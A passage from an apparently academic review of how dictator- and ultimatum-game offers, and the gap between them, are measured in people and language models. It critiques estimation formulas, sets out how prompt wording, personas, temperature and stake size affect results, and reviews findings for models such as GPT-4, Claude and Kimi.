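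Language models that give nearly half as dictators leave even less room for a gap. The small model in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave 46.4 per cent under the neutral dictator prompt, so its gap could be at most 3.6 points unless it offered more than half. Small differences in wording can also easily obscure a gap that small. Such a model has little room to raise its offer even if it responds to the threat of rejection, so a gap near zero is weak evidence that it ignores the threat.

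### Whether the two motives add up

The effects of fairness and fear of rejection are not additive in the calculation, although calling the dictator offer intrinsic and the rest of the ultimatum offer strategic assumes that they are. The person with the squared penalty gives 25 as a dictator and offers 40 in the ultimatum game when offers of 40 are safe. A selfish proposer with the same beliefs also offers 40. If the effects were additive, the fair-minded person would offer 65, with 25 for fairness and 40 for fear of rejection.

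The amount we attribute to each motive depends on which one we remove first. Removing the threat of rejection lowers the offer from 40 to 25, so fear of rejection seems to account for 15 and fairness for 25. If we remove fairness first, the offer stays at 40, so fear of rejection seems to account for all 40 and fairness for nothing. The offer gap uses the first method only because experimenters can remove the responder's veto but not a person's concern for others.

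The proposer with a β of 0.6 is a more extreme case, because removing the threat of rejection doesn't change their offer. The gap and the strategic share are therefore both zero. But if this proposer stopped caring about fairness, they would still offer 40 out of fear of rejection. Either motive alone would explain most of the offer, but the subtraction attributes all of it to fairness.

Moral concern can also strengthen social preferences. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine the Fehr-Schmidt utility with a moral concern about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A person with this concern is reluctant to make an offer that they would reject themselves, because two people who both acted that way would end up with nothing. Among people who only slightly mind getting less than the other player, a stronger moral concern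 raises both the offers they make and the smallest offer they accept.

This kind of moral concern would be hard to classify using the offer gap. Someone who has it imagines everyone dividing the stake as they do, without knowing which role they will have. If money is worth the same to rich and poor players, this person expects half the stake on average whatever the division, so the concern gives a dictator no reason to share. It raises the offer only in the ultimatum game, where a rejection destroys the money. Subtracting the dictator offer from the ultimatum offer would therefore count the increase as strategic, even though the proposer may be following a principle without calculating the chance of rejection.

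### Estimating guilt from ultimatum offers

Some researchers estimate β from ultimatum offers alone. Fehr and Schmidt do this by assuming that proposers know what proportion of responders has each α. They work out which offer suits each range of β, then choose a distribution of β that matches the offers people make. They describe their test as rather crude. An offer of a third fits a low β under their assumption, but a proposer with different beliefs about responders could make the same offer with a different β.

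Bellemare and colleagues show that estimates of proposers' preferences depend on what proposers are assumed to believe about acceptance. They asked ultimatum proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer, and used the answers to estimate the proposers' preferences. They then set the chance of acceptance to 1, predicted what people would give as dictators, and compared the predictions with the gifts of a separate group of 260 dictators. The predictions were close, although somewhat off for the shares of dictators giving just below and just above half. The experimenters had left out the equal split to make proposers choose a side. When they assumed instead that proposers knew the true acceptance rates, they predicted that 67.1 per cent of dictators would give nothing and that almost nobody would give 45 per cent, which was the most common gift.

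Measuring beliefs also made it possible to distinguish proposers who made similar offers for different reasons. Both young, highly educated people and older, less educated people were predicted to offer close to half in the ultimatum game. The young and educated seem to have done so because they expected lower offers to be rejected, since they were predicted to give the least as dictators. The older and less educated seem to have disliked being ahead. Estimating β from ultimatum offers without accounting for beliefs would have missed this difference.

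Proposers expected lower acceptance when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would reject it, and Bellemare and colleagues had to correct for the wording. They also found no sign that the dislike of being ahead grows faster than the lead, so the squared penalty above is only one way to model dictators who give less than half. Differences in β between people, together with some error in their choices, fitted the Dutch data about as well.

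Studies of language models have used a much simpler method. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had models play the ultimatum game with stakes of $2 to $10 and calculated β as 1 minus the average share of the stake offered. They took the method from Blanco and colleagues' earlier work on people. GPT-4 offered 46 per cent on average, which gives a β of 0.54.

This formula has the wrong sign for ultimatum offers. Ross and colleagues describe β as the tendency to offer more money than necessary, but their formula gives a smaller β for a larger offer. Llama 2 13B, which offered 56 per cent, gets a β of 0.44, lower than GPT-4's. The formula, 1 − s/stake, would be correct if s were the amount at which someone is indifferent between keeping the whole stake, with the other player getting nothing, and both players getting s. An ultimatum offer is not such an amount.

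Applying the formula to the worked proposers shows the size of the problem:

| Proposer | True β | Ultimatum offer | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, expects any positive offer to be accepted | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Selfish, thinks 40 is safe | 0 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Dislikes being ahead a little | 0.4 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Dislikes being ahead a lot | 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 |

The formula assigns a higher guilt parameter, β, to both selfish proposers than to the one who would share with a powerless stranger. A formula in which β rose with the offer would rank them better, but it would still give the same β to the selfish proposer and the one whose actual β is 0.4, because their offers are identical.

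Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, apply a similar approach to Gemma-7B, a small Google model. The model played both roles in the ultimatum game 100 times at each stake from 2 to 10, but did not play a dictator game. They estimate β at about 0.542 from the average offer and interpret this as a strong aversion to keeping an unfair advantage. They also estimate α at about 0.454 and conclude that the model reverses the usual human pattern, in which people mind being behind more than being ahead.

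The article does not state the formula for β. If it is the one Ross and colleagues use, a β of 0.542 corresponds to an average offer of 45.8 per cent. A proposer who always offers half, rounded down to a whole number, would average 45.6 per cent over stakes of 2 to 10. So would a proposer with any β above 0.5, since they would also rather be one unit ahead than one behind. A selfish proposer who expects anything much below half to be rejected could come close too. The same offers are therefore compatible with no guilt at all. The claim that Gemma reverses the human pattern depends on this β, so it is no more secure than the estimate.

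One result counts against a purely strategic explanation. As a responder, Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who expected others to respond as Gemma does would offer the minimum. But there is no evidence that Gemma expects this when it proposes. It may have learned from human text that people reject low offers, even though it accepts them itself. Asking it how likely each offer was to be accepted, as Bellemare and colleagues did with people, would have given some evidence of its expectations, and adding a dictator game would have shown what it offers when the recipient can't refuse.

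A dictator game removes the responder's decision, but it does not measure β precisely either. Under the Fehr-Schmidt utility, giving nothing shows only that β is below 0.5, and giving half shows only that it is above. Finding the exact value would require varying how much the recipient gets for each unit given, for example by multiplying gifts. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) note in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that Cook and colleagues have estimated language models' dislike of unequal payoffs from dictator-style divisions, where the model doesn't have to anticipate a response.

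It is less clear that preferences measured this way carry over to games with a second decision maker. Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 different sets of priorities and compared their answers on standard preference tests with their choices in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in another. None of the three was an ultimatum game. If the result extends to bargaining, though, a β estimated from dictator offers could be a poor guide to the same model's preferences when it faces a responder, and the subtraction behind the offer gap relies on that β being a good guide.

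Abels and colleagues also allow for lapses, occasional choices that don't depend on the value of the options. Lapses shrink the offer gap even when preferences and beliefs stay the same. Suppose the selfish proposer who gives 0 and offers 40 picks a number from 0 to 100 at random one time in five. Their average offers become 10 and 42, and the gap falls from 40 points to 32. The dictator offer now looks like slight intrinsic fairness, although the proposer has none.

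## Putting both games to a language model under matched conditions

To measure a model's offer gap, an experimenter needs one prompt for each game, and the two should differ only in the responder's power to refuse. The model answers both prompts many times under the same settings. Careless choices can create a gap that the rejection threat did not cause, or hide one that it did.

### Writing the two prompts

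A simple method is to write the dictator prompt first and then add the veto. The dictator prompt might be: "You and another player have 100 dollars to divide. Choose how much the other player gets. You keep the rest." The ultimatum prompt adds: "The other player can accept or reject your choice. If they reject it, you both get nothing." Both prompts end with the same request for an answer and avoid the words "dictator", "proposer" and "responder", which a model may associate with published experiments.

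Role names are easy to leave unmatched. Zhang and colleagues' prompts call the model a "decision maker" in the dictator game and a "proposer" in the ultimatum game, so subtracting one offer from the other would mix the effect of the veto with the effect of the name. Zhang and colleagues were testing whether a change to the model's internal activity that raised dictator giving would also raise offers elsewhere, which it did, and were not measuring an offer gap. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, avoid most of this problem by keeping "proposer" in both games and changing only the other player's role name.

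Hints about sensible play can hide a gap between dictator and ultimatum offers. The prompts in that study, adapted from an experiment designed to elicit low offers from people, state that the smallest possible offer leaves the proposer with the most money. A model that follows this advice offers almost nothing in both games, even if without it the model would have offered more when the responder could reject.

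Another way to match the prompts is to mention rejection in both and change only its consequence. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used a dictator game in which the other player can reject the offer, but the proposer then keeps the whole pot. The models sometimes justified their offers with reasons that make no sense when the proposer profits from a rejection. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly by noting that offers of 40 to 50 per cent are commonly accepted. Google's Gemma 3 explained its tiny offer as a bet that the other player would take something rather than nothing.

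If the word "reject" alone cues the ultimatum game, including it in the dictator prompt may raise the dictator offer and shrink the gap. Without the word, though, the two prompts differ in vocabulary. An experimenter can run the dictator game with and without the word and see whether the gap changes.

### Point of view

Cook and colleagues also varied who the model was supposed to be. In one version it advised "Player A". In another it played the game itself, in the first person. In the last, the prompt described the game from outside and then asked the model to take the role of Player A. Adding up their regression estimates gives the following average offers, for prompts that did not ask for a reason:

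| Model | Adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs are identical across each row. If an experimenter wrote the dictator prompt in the first person and the ultimatum prompt in the third, Mistral Small 3.1 could show a gap of 28 points without responding to the veto, which is larger than the 24-point gap among paid players in 1994. OLMo 2 would show almost no gap, so the same mismatch could make one model look strategic and another look fair.

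The setting also affects offers. When Cook and colleagues rewrote their dictator game as a foreign exchange trade, offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell all the way to zero. Based on the models' written reasoning, they argue that the trade setting lowers offers partly by steering the models away from what they know of the academic literature. But it also turns a gift into a price discount, and a trader has less reason than a player in a sharing game to give money away. The lower offers therefore don't show that the models' fairness in the plain game was only recall of that literature.

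### System prompts and personas

Einwiller and colleagues tested how much the content of the system prompt matters in the dictator game on eight models, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They compared an empty system prompt, three very short ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones attributed to DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. With each system prompt, every model received ten neutral wordings of the game ten times each, with $10 to divide, for up to 100 replies per condition.

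The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The long DeepSeek prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama clearly more generous, and the Grok prompt did the same to Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any of them. Einwiller and colleagues plot the distributions without giving averages, so the direction of these shifts is clearer than their size. They also inconsistently list Llama both among the models that changed and among those that did not.

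Whatever the system prompt, most models still typically split evenly. When models departed from an even split, they tended to give away more than half, especially Grok, Gemini and Llama, while Qwen was more often selfish. Ultimatum proposers have little reason to offer more than half, so a system prompt that pushes dictator gifts above half could make the offer gap negative. It could also raise both offers equally and leave the gap unchanged. Einwiller and colleagues did not run the ultimatum game, so their results do not show which happens.

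Personas, which describe a character for the model to adopt, can have larger effects. Zhang and colleagues more than halved the dictator gift with one word. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open models personalities ranging from cooperative to ruthlessly selfish. Each model then proposed either an equal split or an 80:20 split in its own favour in a €40 ultimatum game. Across the models, the share of equal splits fell from 91 per cent with the kindest personality to 17 per cent with the most selfish. This cut the average offer from about 47 to about 25 per cent of the stake, although the veto stayed the same. The 22-point fall is about as large as the gap that removing the veto produced in people in 1994.

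More detailed personas had less effect in tests by Cook and colleagues, who drew 60 invented Americans from a dataset with details such as age, job and city. The choice of persona explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator offers, but less than 6 per cent for each of the other six models. Moving the description between the system prompt and the user's message also changed Gemma 3's average offer by 18.5 points. An experimenter therefore has to keep the persona's wording and position the same in both games.

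An instruction to behave like a person is also a persona. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, found that a human-like identity alone did not produce human-like giving in the dictator game, and that the effects of personas varied between models and prompts without a clear pattern. Polachek and colleagues found that adding an instruction to respond as a human raised ultimatum offers in seven of ten models. Including such an instruction in only one game's prompt would distort the gap. If both prompts include it, the model could imitate what it has read about human proposers, and a human-sized gap would then be weak evidence about how the model plays by default.

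### Temperature and reasoning mode

Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. At 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. For any temperature T above 0, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

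Suppose a model answers only 0 or 50. In the ultimatum game it assigns a probability of 55 per cent to 50, and in the dictator game 45 per cent. Changing the temperature changes the gap:

| Temperature | Average ultimatum offer | Average dictator offer | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 13 | 23 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The model is the same in every row. At a temperature of 0 its offers look entirely strategic, although the veto has changed its probabilities only slightly. Low temperatures can also hide a gap. If, at a temperature of 1, the model had a 90 per cent chance of offering 50 in the ultimatum game and a 60 per cent chance in the dictator game, and otherwise offered 0, the gap would be 15 points. At a temperature of 0 it would be zero.

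Temperature may often have little effect. Ferraz and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, which would be expected if their models usually strongly favoured one answer. Reporting the temperature is still necessary, and a temperature of 1, which Einwiller and colleagues used, has the advantage that answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities.

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user can often switch this on or off. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that models with reasoning switched on made more consistent choices and came closer to maximizing expected winnings. The gambles it tested did not involve sharing money, but a proposer who maximizes expected winnings gives nothing as a dictator and offers enough to avoid rejection in the ultimatum game. Reasoning might therefore widen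 the gap between the two offers, and switching it on for only one game would confound the comparison.

In the dictator offers that Cook and colleagues collected, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on wording. Phi 4 Reasoning, a variant trained to reason at length, offered 30 per cent as an adviser, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary Phi 4. In the third-person version, they offered 44 and 45 per cent respectively. The two models were trained separately, so the difference may have causes other than reasoning.

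### Replies and the size of the stake

Many experiments require the model to reply with only a number. This makes the data easy to process, but a model with reasoning switched off then has to make its offer without first writing anything about what the responder might do. A small gap under this format may mean that the model had no chance to work out the consequences of a rejection.

A bare number can also be ambiguous. If a model answers 80, it may mean the amount it gives, which would be generous, or the amount it keeps, which would be selfish. The confusion matters most for offers far from an equal split, which reveal the most about a model. Asking for both amounts solves this, because the experimenter can discard replies that don't add up to the stake. Einwiller and colleagues let the models answer freely, then had each one convert its own answer into a record of what it kept and gave.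 This preserves the model's explanation but adds a step in which the model can misread its answer.

A small stake can hide a small gap between the two games, because whole-dollar offers from $10 are 10 percentage points apart. A model that would otherwise offer 47 per cent in one game and 50 in the other may offer $5 in both. With 100 units, possible offers are one point apart. The stake can also affect offers, although models differ in this. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference to dictator offers. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Gemini also gave away a far larger share of an amount in "BTC" than of the same amount in "Bitcoin". Both prompts therefore need the same sum written in the same way.

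It is reasonable to discard refusals and replies with no usable number, but doing so can bias the gap if the model refuses more often in one game or if the discarded replies would have differed from the rest. In the data of Polachek and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 1,220 usable ultimatum replies out of 1,500 and 1,256 usable dictator replies. If the 280 missing ultimatum offers could have been anything from nothing to half the stake, the true average could lie anywhere in a range about 9 points wide. Experimenters should report the number of valid replies for each game and treat a small gap with caution when many are missing.

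### Draws and wordings

Suppose 150 draws per game give an average dictator offer of 0.48 of the stake, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and an average ultimatum offer of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The offer gap is 0.02. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the experimenter repeated the draws, is

√(0.06² ÷ 150 + 0.04² ÷ 150) ≈ 0.006

The gap is 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus about 0.012, or about two standard errors. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically clear, but it is negligible in practice. People offer 12 to 24 points more when the other player can refuse, while this model offers 2 points more.

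The narrow interval applies only to these two prompts. Repeated draws from one prompt are not separate subjects, so the interval does not show whether the gap would remain if the wording changed.

An experimenter can write several versions of the game, each a pair of prompts with the same wording apart from the veto, and calculate one gap from each pair. Pairing helps because a phrase that makes the model more generous probably does so in both games, and subtracting one offer from the other removes the shared effect. Suppose offers in each game vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the two games used unrelated wordings, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. With the same wordings and a correlation of 0.7 between the two offers, this falls to about 0.08.

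Suppose ten such pairs give an average gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error is 0.08 ÷ √10, or about 0.025. With only ten gaps, the 95 per cent interval extends a little more than two standard errors either side of the average, from about −0.04 to 0.08, so the data can't show whether the model offers more in the ultimatum game or the dictator game. Drawing more replies from the same ten pairs would not help much. Narrowing the interval to about 0.025 either side would take around 40 pairs.

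The wordings also need to be neutral, which is a matter of judgement. Einwiller and colleagues wrote their ten by hand because they doubted that a model would write neutral ones. But versions written by the same few people are likely to resemble each other, so the true variation may be larger than the measured variation.

### Showing that there is no gap

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference between the games, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the model treats them alike. The ten pairs above do not rule out a gap of 0.08, which is two thirds of the smallest estimate for humans.

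A claim of no gap needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest gap they would regard as unimportant, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. The usual method is to check that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90 per cent because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent significance level.

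The 150 draws from one pair of prompts pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Their 90 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 3 points, so the gap for these prompts is different from zero but too small to matter. The ten pairs fail the test because their interval runs from about −3 to 7 points. They cannot show whether the model has a gap.

The experimenter has to set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval, and almost any result would count as equivalence. The margin also has to suit the model. With a margin of 5 points, a model that gives more than 45 per cent as a dictator and never offers more than half would pass the equivalence test however strongly it responded to the rejection threat.

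### Averages and ratios

Cook and colleagues found that the dictator offers of several models cluster near zero and near half, so averages describe these models badly. Under the first-person prompt, Mistral Small 3.2 offered 29 per cent on average, but it may rarely have offered close to that amount.

A model can also respond to the veto without changing its average offer. If it gives half the stake in half of its dictator draws and nothing in the rest, but offers 25 per cent in every ultimatum draw, the average is the same in both games and the gap is zero. Reporting the share of replies at zero, at half and in between would show the change. For a model that answers only zero or half, the clearest measure is how much more often it offers half when the other player can refuse.

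Mixed replies also require more draws. When half the replies offer nothing and half offer an equal split, the standard deviation is 0.25, about five times as large as in the earlier example. With 150 draws per game, the gap is then uncertain by almost 6 percentage points either way.

The strategic share is even less reliable when a model offers very little. With a dictator offer of 0.03 and an ultimatum offer of 0.02, the gap is −1 point, but the strategic share is (0.02 − 0.03) ÷ 0.02, or −50 per cent. The share would be zero if the ultimatum offer were 0.03, and −200 per cent if it were 0.01. A change of one unit in a stake of 100 can therefore make an unremarkable model seem to react perversely to the threat of rejection.

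When strategic shares are averaged over several wordings, a share calculated from tiny offers can distort the average. Suppose one wording gives an ultimatum offer of 0.40 and a dictator offer of 0.20, for a share of 50 per cent, and another gives the 0.02 and 0.03 above. The average share is zero. If the experimenter averages the offers first, the ultimatum offer is 0.21 and the dictator offer 0.115, which gives a share of 45 per cent. The second method is more stable because tiny offers have little weight in it, but it hides the fact that the model offered almost nothing under one wording, which only the separate offers for each wording show.

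## Results from language models that played both games

The sign of the offer gap differs between studies that give language models both games. Some models offer more when the other player can refuse, as people do, while others offer less, sometimes by a wide margin.

### GPT-3.5 as an adviser

*GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) compared the two games using text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model. Newer models replaced it long ago, but its results show that even a very precisely measured gap can be hard to interpret.

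The researchers asked the model for advice instead of having it play, partly because people ask chatbots for such advice. Each prompt described the game from the point of view of one player, who asked how much of €10 to send. Some prompts also gave the player's age group and gender. With three temperatures and 1,000 replies per version, the model answered about 30,000 requests for each game.

On average, it advised dictators to give €6.44 and ultimatum proposers to offer €4.13. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is €2.28 to €2.33. The offer gap is −23 points, close in size to the 1994 human gap but in the opposite direction. Neither average is an equal split. The ultimatum offer is close to the 40 per cent that people offer, but the dictator gift is more than twice what people give.

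The advised offer fell a lot when the other player could refuse, although Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the advice is not sensitive to the risk of rejection. Fear of rejection could explain part of the drop. Some responders in the Dutch experiment by Bellemare and colleagues refused offers far above half, so a proposer who would like to give 64 per cent might offer 50 to be safe. But that fear cannot explain going down to 41, because offers below half are more likely to be refused than equal splits.

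The model also seems to have misunderstood the rejection rule. The researchers asked it comprehension questions like those given to human participants, ten times each. It answered the dictator questions correctly, but when asked how much money a proposer has after the responder rejects an offer of €2, it answered €10 every time instead of zero. A proposer who keeps everything after a rejection has no reason to fear one, so this mistake could explain why the veto did not raise the offers. It does not explain why the offers stayed as high as 41 per cent, and the model may not have applied the same rule when it gave advice.

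Another test suggests that the model's advice reflected a strong aversion to being ahead. When the person asking could either keep all €10 or leave both players with nothing, the model advised leaving both with nothing in more than 35 per cent of replies. Under the Fehr-Schmidt utility, that advice requires a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible in people. When the person could either take €1 while the other player got €9 or leave both with nothing, the model almost never advised giving up the €1. These results fit the generous dictator gifts but make ultimatum offers below half even harder to explain.

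The gap stayed negative but shrank as the temperature rose, from −27 points at a temperature of 0.5 to −23 at 1 and −19 at 1.5. Higher temperatures spread the replies more widely between 0 and 10, which tends to pull both averages towards the middle. The researchers had also planned runs at a temperature of 0, but a coding mistake left them out. By the time they noticed, OpenAI had updated the model.

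### Ten models with instructions written for Indian villagers

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models as proposers between February 2025 and January 2026. They took their ultimatum instructions from Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, whose *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) describes an experiment with 916 people in villages in Northeast India. Because wages there were low, the experimenters could vary the stake from 20 rupees, less than two hours' pay, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' pay.

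Polachek and colleagues used the same four stakes and added one of 200,000 rupees. In each prompt, they also told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees, the latter being the average that some of the villagers had earned in a task before the game. They queried each model 150 times for every combination of game, stake and starting wealth, for a total of 3,000 queries per model.

Andersen and colleagues wanted to elicit low offers, and they argued for them in their instructions. In the ultimatum prompt, they explain that a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. In the dictator prompt, they make no argument about the other player but still recommend giving the minimum to earn the most. Both prompts begin by telling the model to respond as if it were human and end by asking for only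 a number.

The villagers, who had just received the same argument for offering little, offered 24 per cent of 20 rupees, 17 per cent of 200, 14 per cent of 2,000 and 12 per cent of 20,000. Their overall average of 19 per cent is about half the usual human figure. A model that offers 19 per cent with these instructions therefore resembles people who had heard that argument and were sometimes playing for months of wages. Andersen and colleagues did not run a dictator game, so there is no human offer gap for these instructions.

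### Average offers

The table shows each model's average offers for the four stakes that the villagers also played. Polachek and colleagues report the ultimatum averages. The dictator averages and the gaps come from their results for each stake.

| Proposer | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% | −2 |
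| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | −12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% | −26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| Villagers | 19% | not measured | – |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% | −31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% | −6 |

Five models offer more in the ultimatum game and five offer more in the dictator game. Four of the first five have gaps of 13 to 16 points, within the range of 12 to 24 found in people, although most of the human figures come from experiments in which players were not advised to offer little.

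Similar gaps can come from different offers. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 have gaps of 14 and 16 points, but their strategic shares are about 31 and 80 per cent, because GPT-5.1 gave almost a third of the stake in the dictator game and Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the textbook selfish proposer. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, and its gap is only 4 points, but its strategic share is nearly 100 per cent because it gave nothing in almost all of its dictator replies.

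In their list of the model versions they queried, the researchers give GPT-5's identifier for the model they call GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.5's identifier for the one they call Opus 4.1. Either the names or the identifiers are wrong, so these two rows of the table may be labeled with the wrong models.

The paper's summary table is also easy to misread. The column for whether the dictator allocation is larger than the ultimatum offer is marked "Yes" for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but the text and the detailed results show that these are the five models that offer more in the ultimatum game.

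### The gap at each stake

Averaging over stakes hides large changes in each model's gap. The next table gives the gap in percentage points at each stake, including 200,000 rupees, a stake no villager played for.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 18 | 19 | 15 | −6 |
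| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −12 | −10 | 20 | −5 | −15 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −11 | −5 | −19 | −10 |
| GPT-4 | −32 | −30 | −18 | −22 | −29 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −20 | −47 | −12 | −44 | −25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | −13 | −11 | 0 | −2 |

An experimenter who tested GPT-5.1 at only one stake could conclude that it was fair or that it was strategic, depending on the amount. With 200,000 rupees to divide, the largest stake, it offered 48 per cent in the ultimatum game and 47 per cent in the dictator game, a difference within the margin of error. With 2,000 rupees, it offered 43 per cent in the ultimatum game but only 13 per cent in the dictator game, a larger gap than that of the paid players in 1994.

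GPT-5.1's gap varies mostly because its dictator gifts vary, as is also true across different samples of people. Its ultimatum offers stayed between 42 and 50 per cent, while its dictator gifts ranged from 13 to 47 per cent. Neither prompt contains a reason for generosity to fall sharply at 2,000 rupees and recover at 200,000.

Sonnet 4.5's offers jumped even more abruptly. As a dictator, it gave exactly half in all 300 replies at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, and exactly 20 per cent in all 300 replies at 2,000. Its ultimatum offer was always 40 per cent at both 200 and 2,000 rupees. The gap is therefore −10 percentage points at 200 rupees and 20 at 2,000. Because there was no random variation at either stake, two replies, one for each level of starting wealth, would have shown almost as much as all 300.

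At 20,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gave 35 per cent on average as a dictator. The standard error matches an even split between gifts of 20 and 50 per cent. Half the replies came from a prompt that mentioned starting wealth and half from one that didn't, so the model may have answered the two versions differently. If so, mentioning a sum that had no effect on the game's payoffs changed its gift by 30 percentage points.

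The villagers' offers, by contrast, fell steadily as the stake rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the only model whose ultimatum offers also fell steadily, from 6 per cent to zero. Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5 per cent of 200 rupees, 19 per cent of 2,000 and 0.5 per cent of 20,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9 per cent of the smallest stake, 39 per cent of the next two and 10 per cent of the largest. Polachek and colleagues suggest that such models lack a strong sense of how the size of a stake should influence behaviour. The gap measured at one stake is therefore a poor predictor of the gap at another.

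Two of the models that count as offering more in the dictator game did not do so at every stake. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered almost the same in both games at 20 and 20,000 rupees. Sonnet 4.5 had an average gap of only −2 points, and at 2,000 rupees it offered twice as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5 offered more in the dictator game at all five stakes.

### Whether five models fail to tell the games apart

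Polachek and colleagues interpret the negative gaps as a failure to distinguish between games with and without retaliation, and conclude that half of the models do not understand the strategic nature of an ultimatum offer. This interpretation does not fit the numbers well. A model that could not tell the games apart would make about the same offer in both, as a model that always splits equally does. GPT-4 offered 23 per cent in the ultimatum game and 49 per cent in the dictator game, so it responded strongly to the difference between the prompts, but in the opposite direction from people.

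Kimi K1.5 is the clearest counterexample. It offered exactly one rupee in all 300 ultimatum replies at a stake of 20 rupees and in all 300 at 200 rupees. By backward induction, this is the best offer for a selfish proposer facing a selfish responder, and the ultimatum prompt contains the full argument for it. Kimi K1.5 may have worked out the argument or just followed the prompt's advice, but in either case its low offers are not evidence that it overlooked the responder's decision. Surprisingly, it gave 25 per cent of the 20 rupees and 47 per cent of the 200 rupees in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say.

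A low ultimatum offer can therefore result from following the prompt. The researchers recommended the minimum offer in both games but justified it differently, so its effects on the two offers may not cancel out in the gap. The ultimatum prompt bases the recommendation on an argument about what the responder will accept, while the dictator prompt bases it only on the proposer's wish for money. A model may follow advice that comes with an argument and ignore a plain invitation to be selfish. It may also treat the ultimatum prompt as a textbook exercise with a known answer and the dictator prompt as a question about how to treat someone. The experiment does not separate these explanations because it has no version without the recommendation.

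Either explanation fits GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which gave close to half as dictators despite the recommendation and offered much less in the ultimatum game, where the recommendation came with reasons. But the explanations do not fit every model. GPT-5.1 was given the same reasons and still offered 45 per cent on average in the ultimatum game, while Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictators, even though the recommendation in that game came without reasons.

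The calculation that combines fairness and fear of rejection also rules out a negative gap, as long as preferences are the same in both games and larger offers are no less likely to be accepted. Telling the model that responders accept anything should therefore reduce the gap to about zero, but not below it. A gap of −26 or −31 points means that something in the ultimatum prompt other than the expected chance of acceptance made the model less generous, which ignorance of the veto alone would not do.

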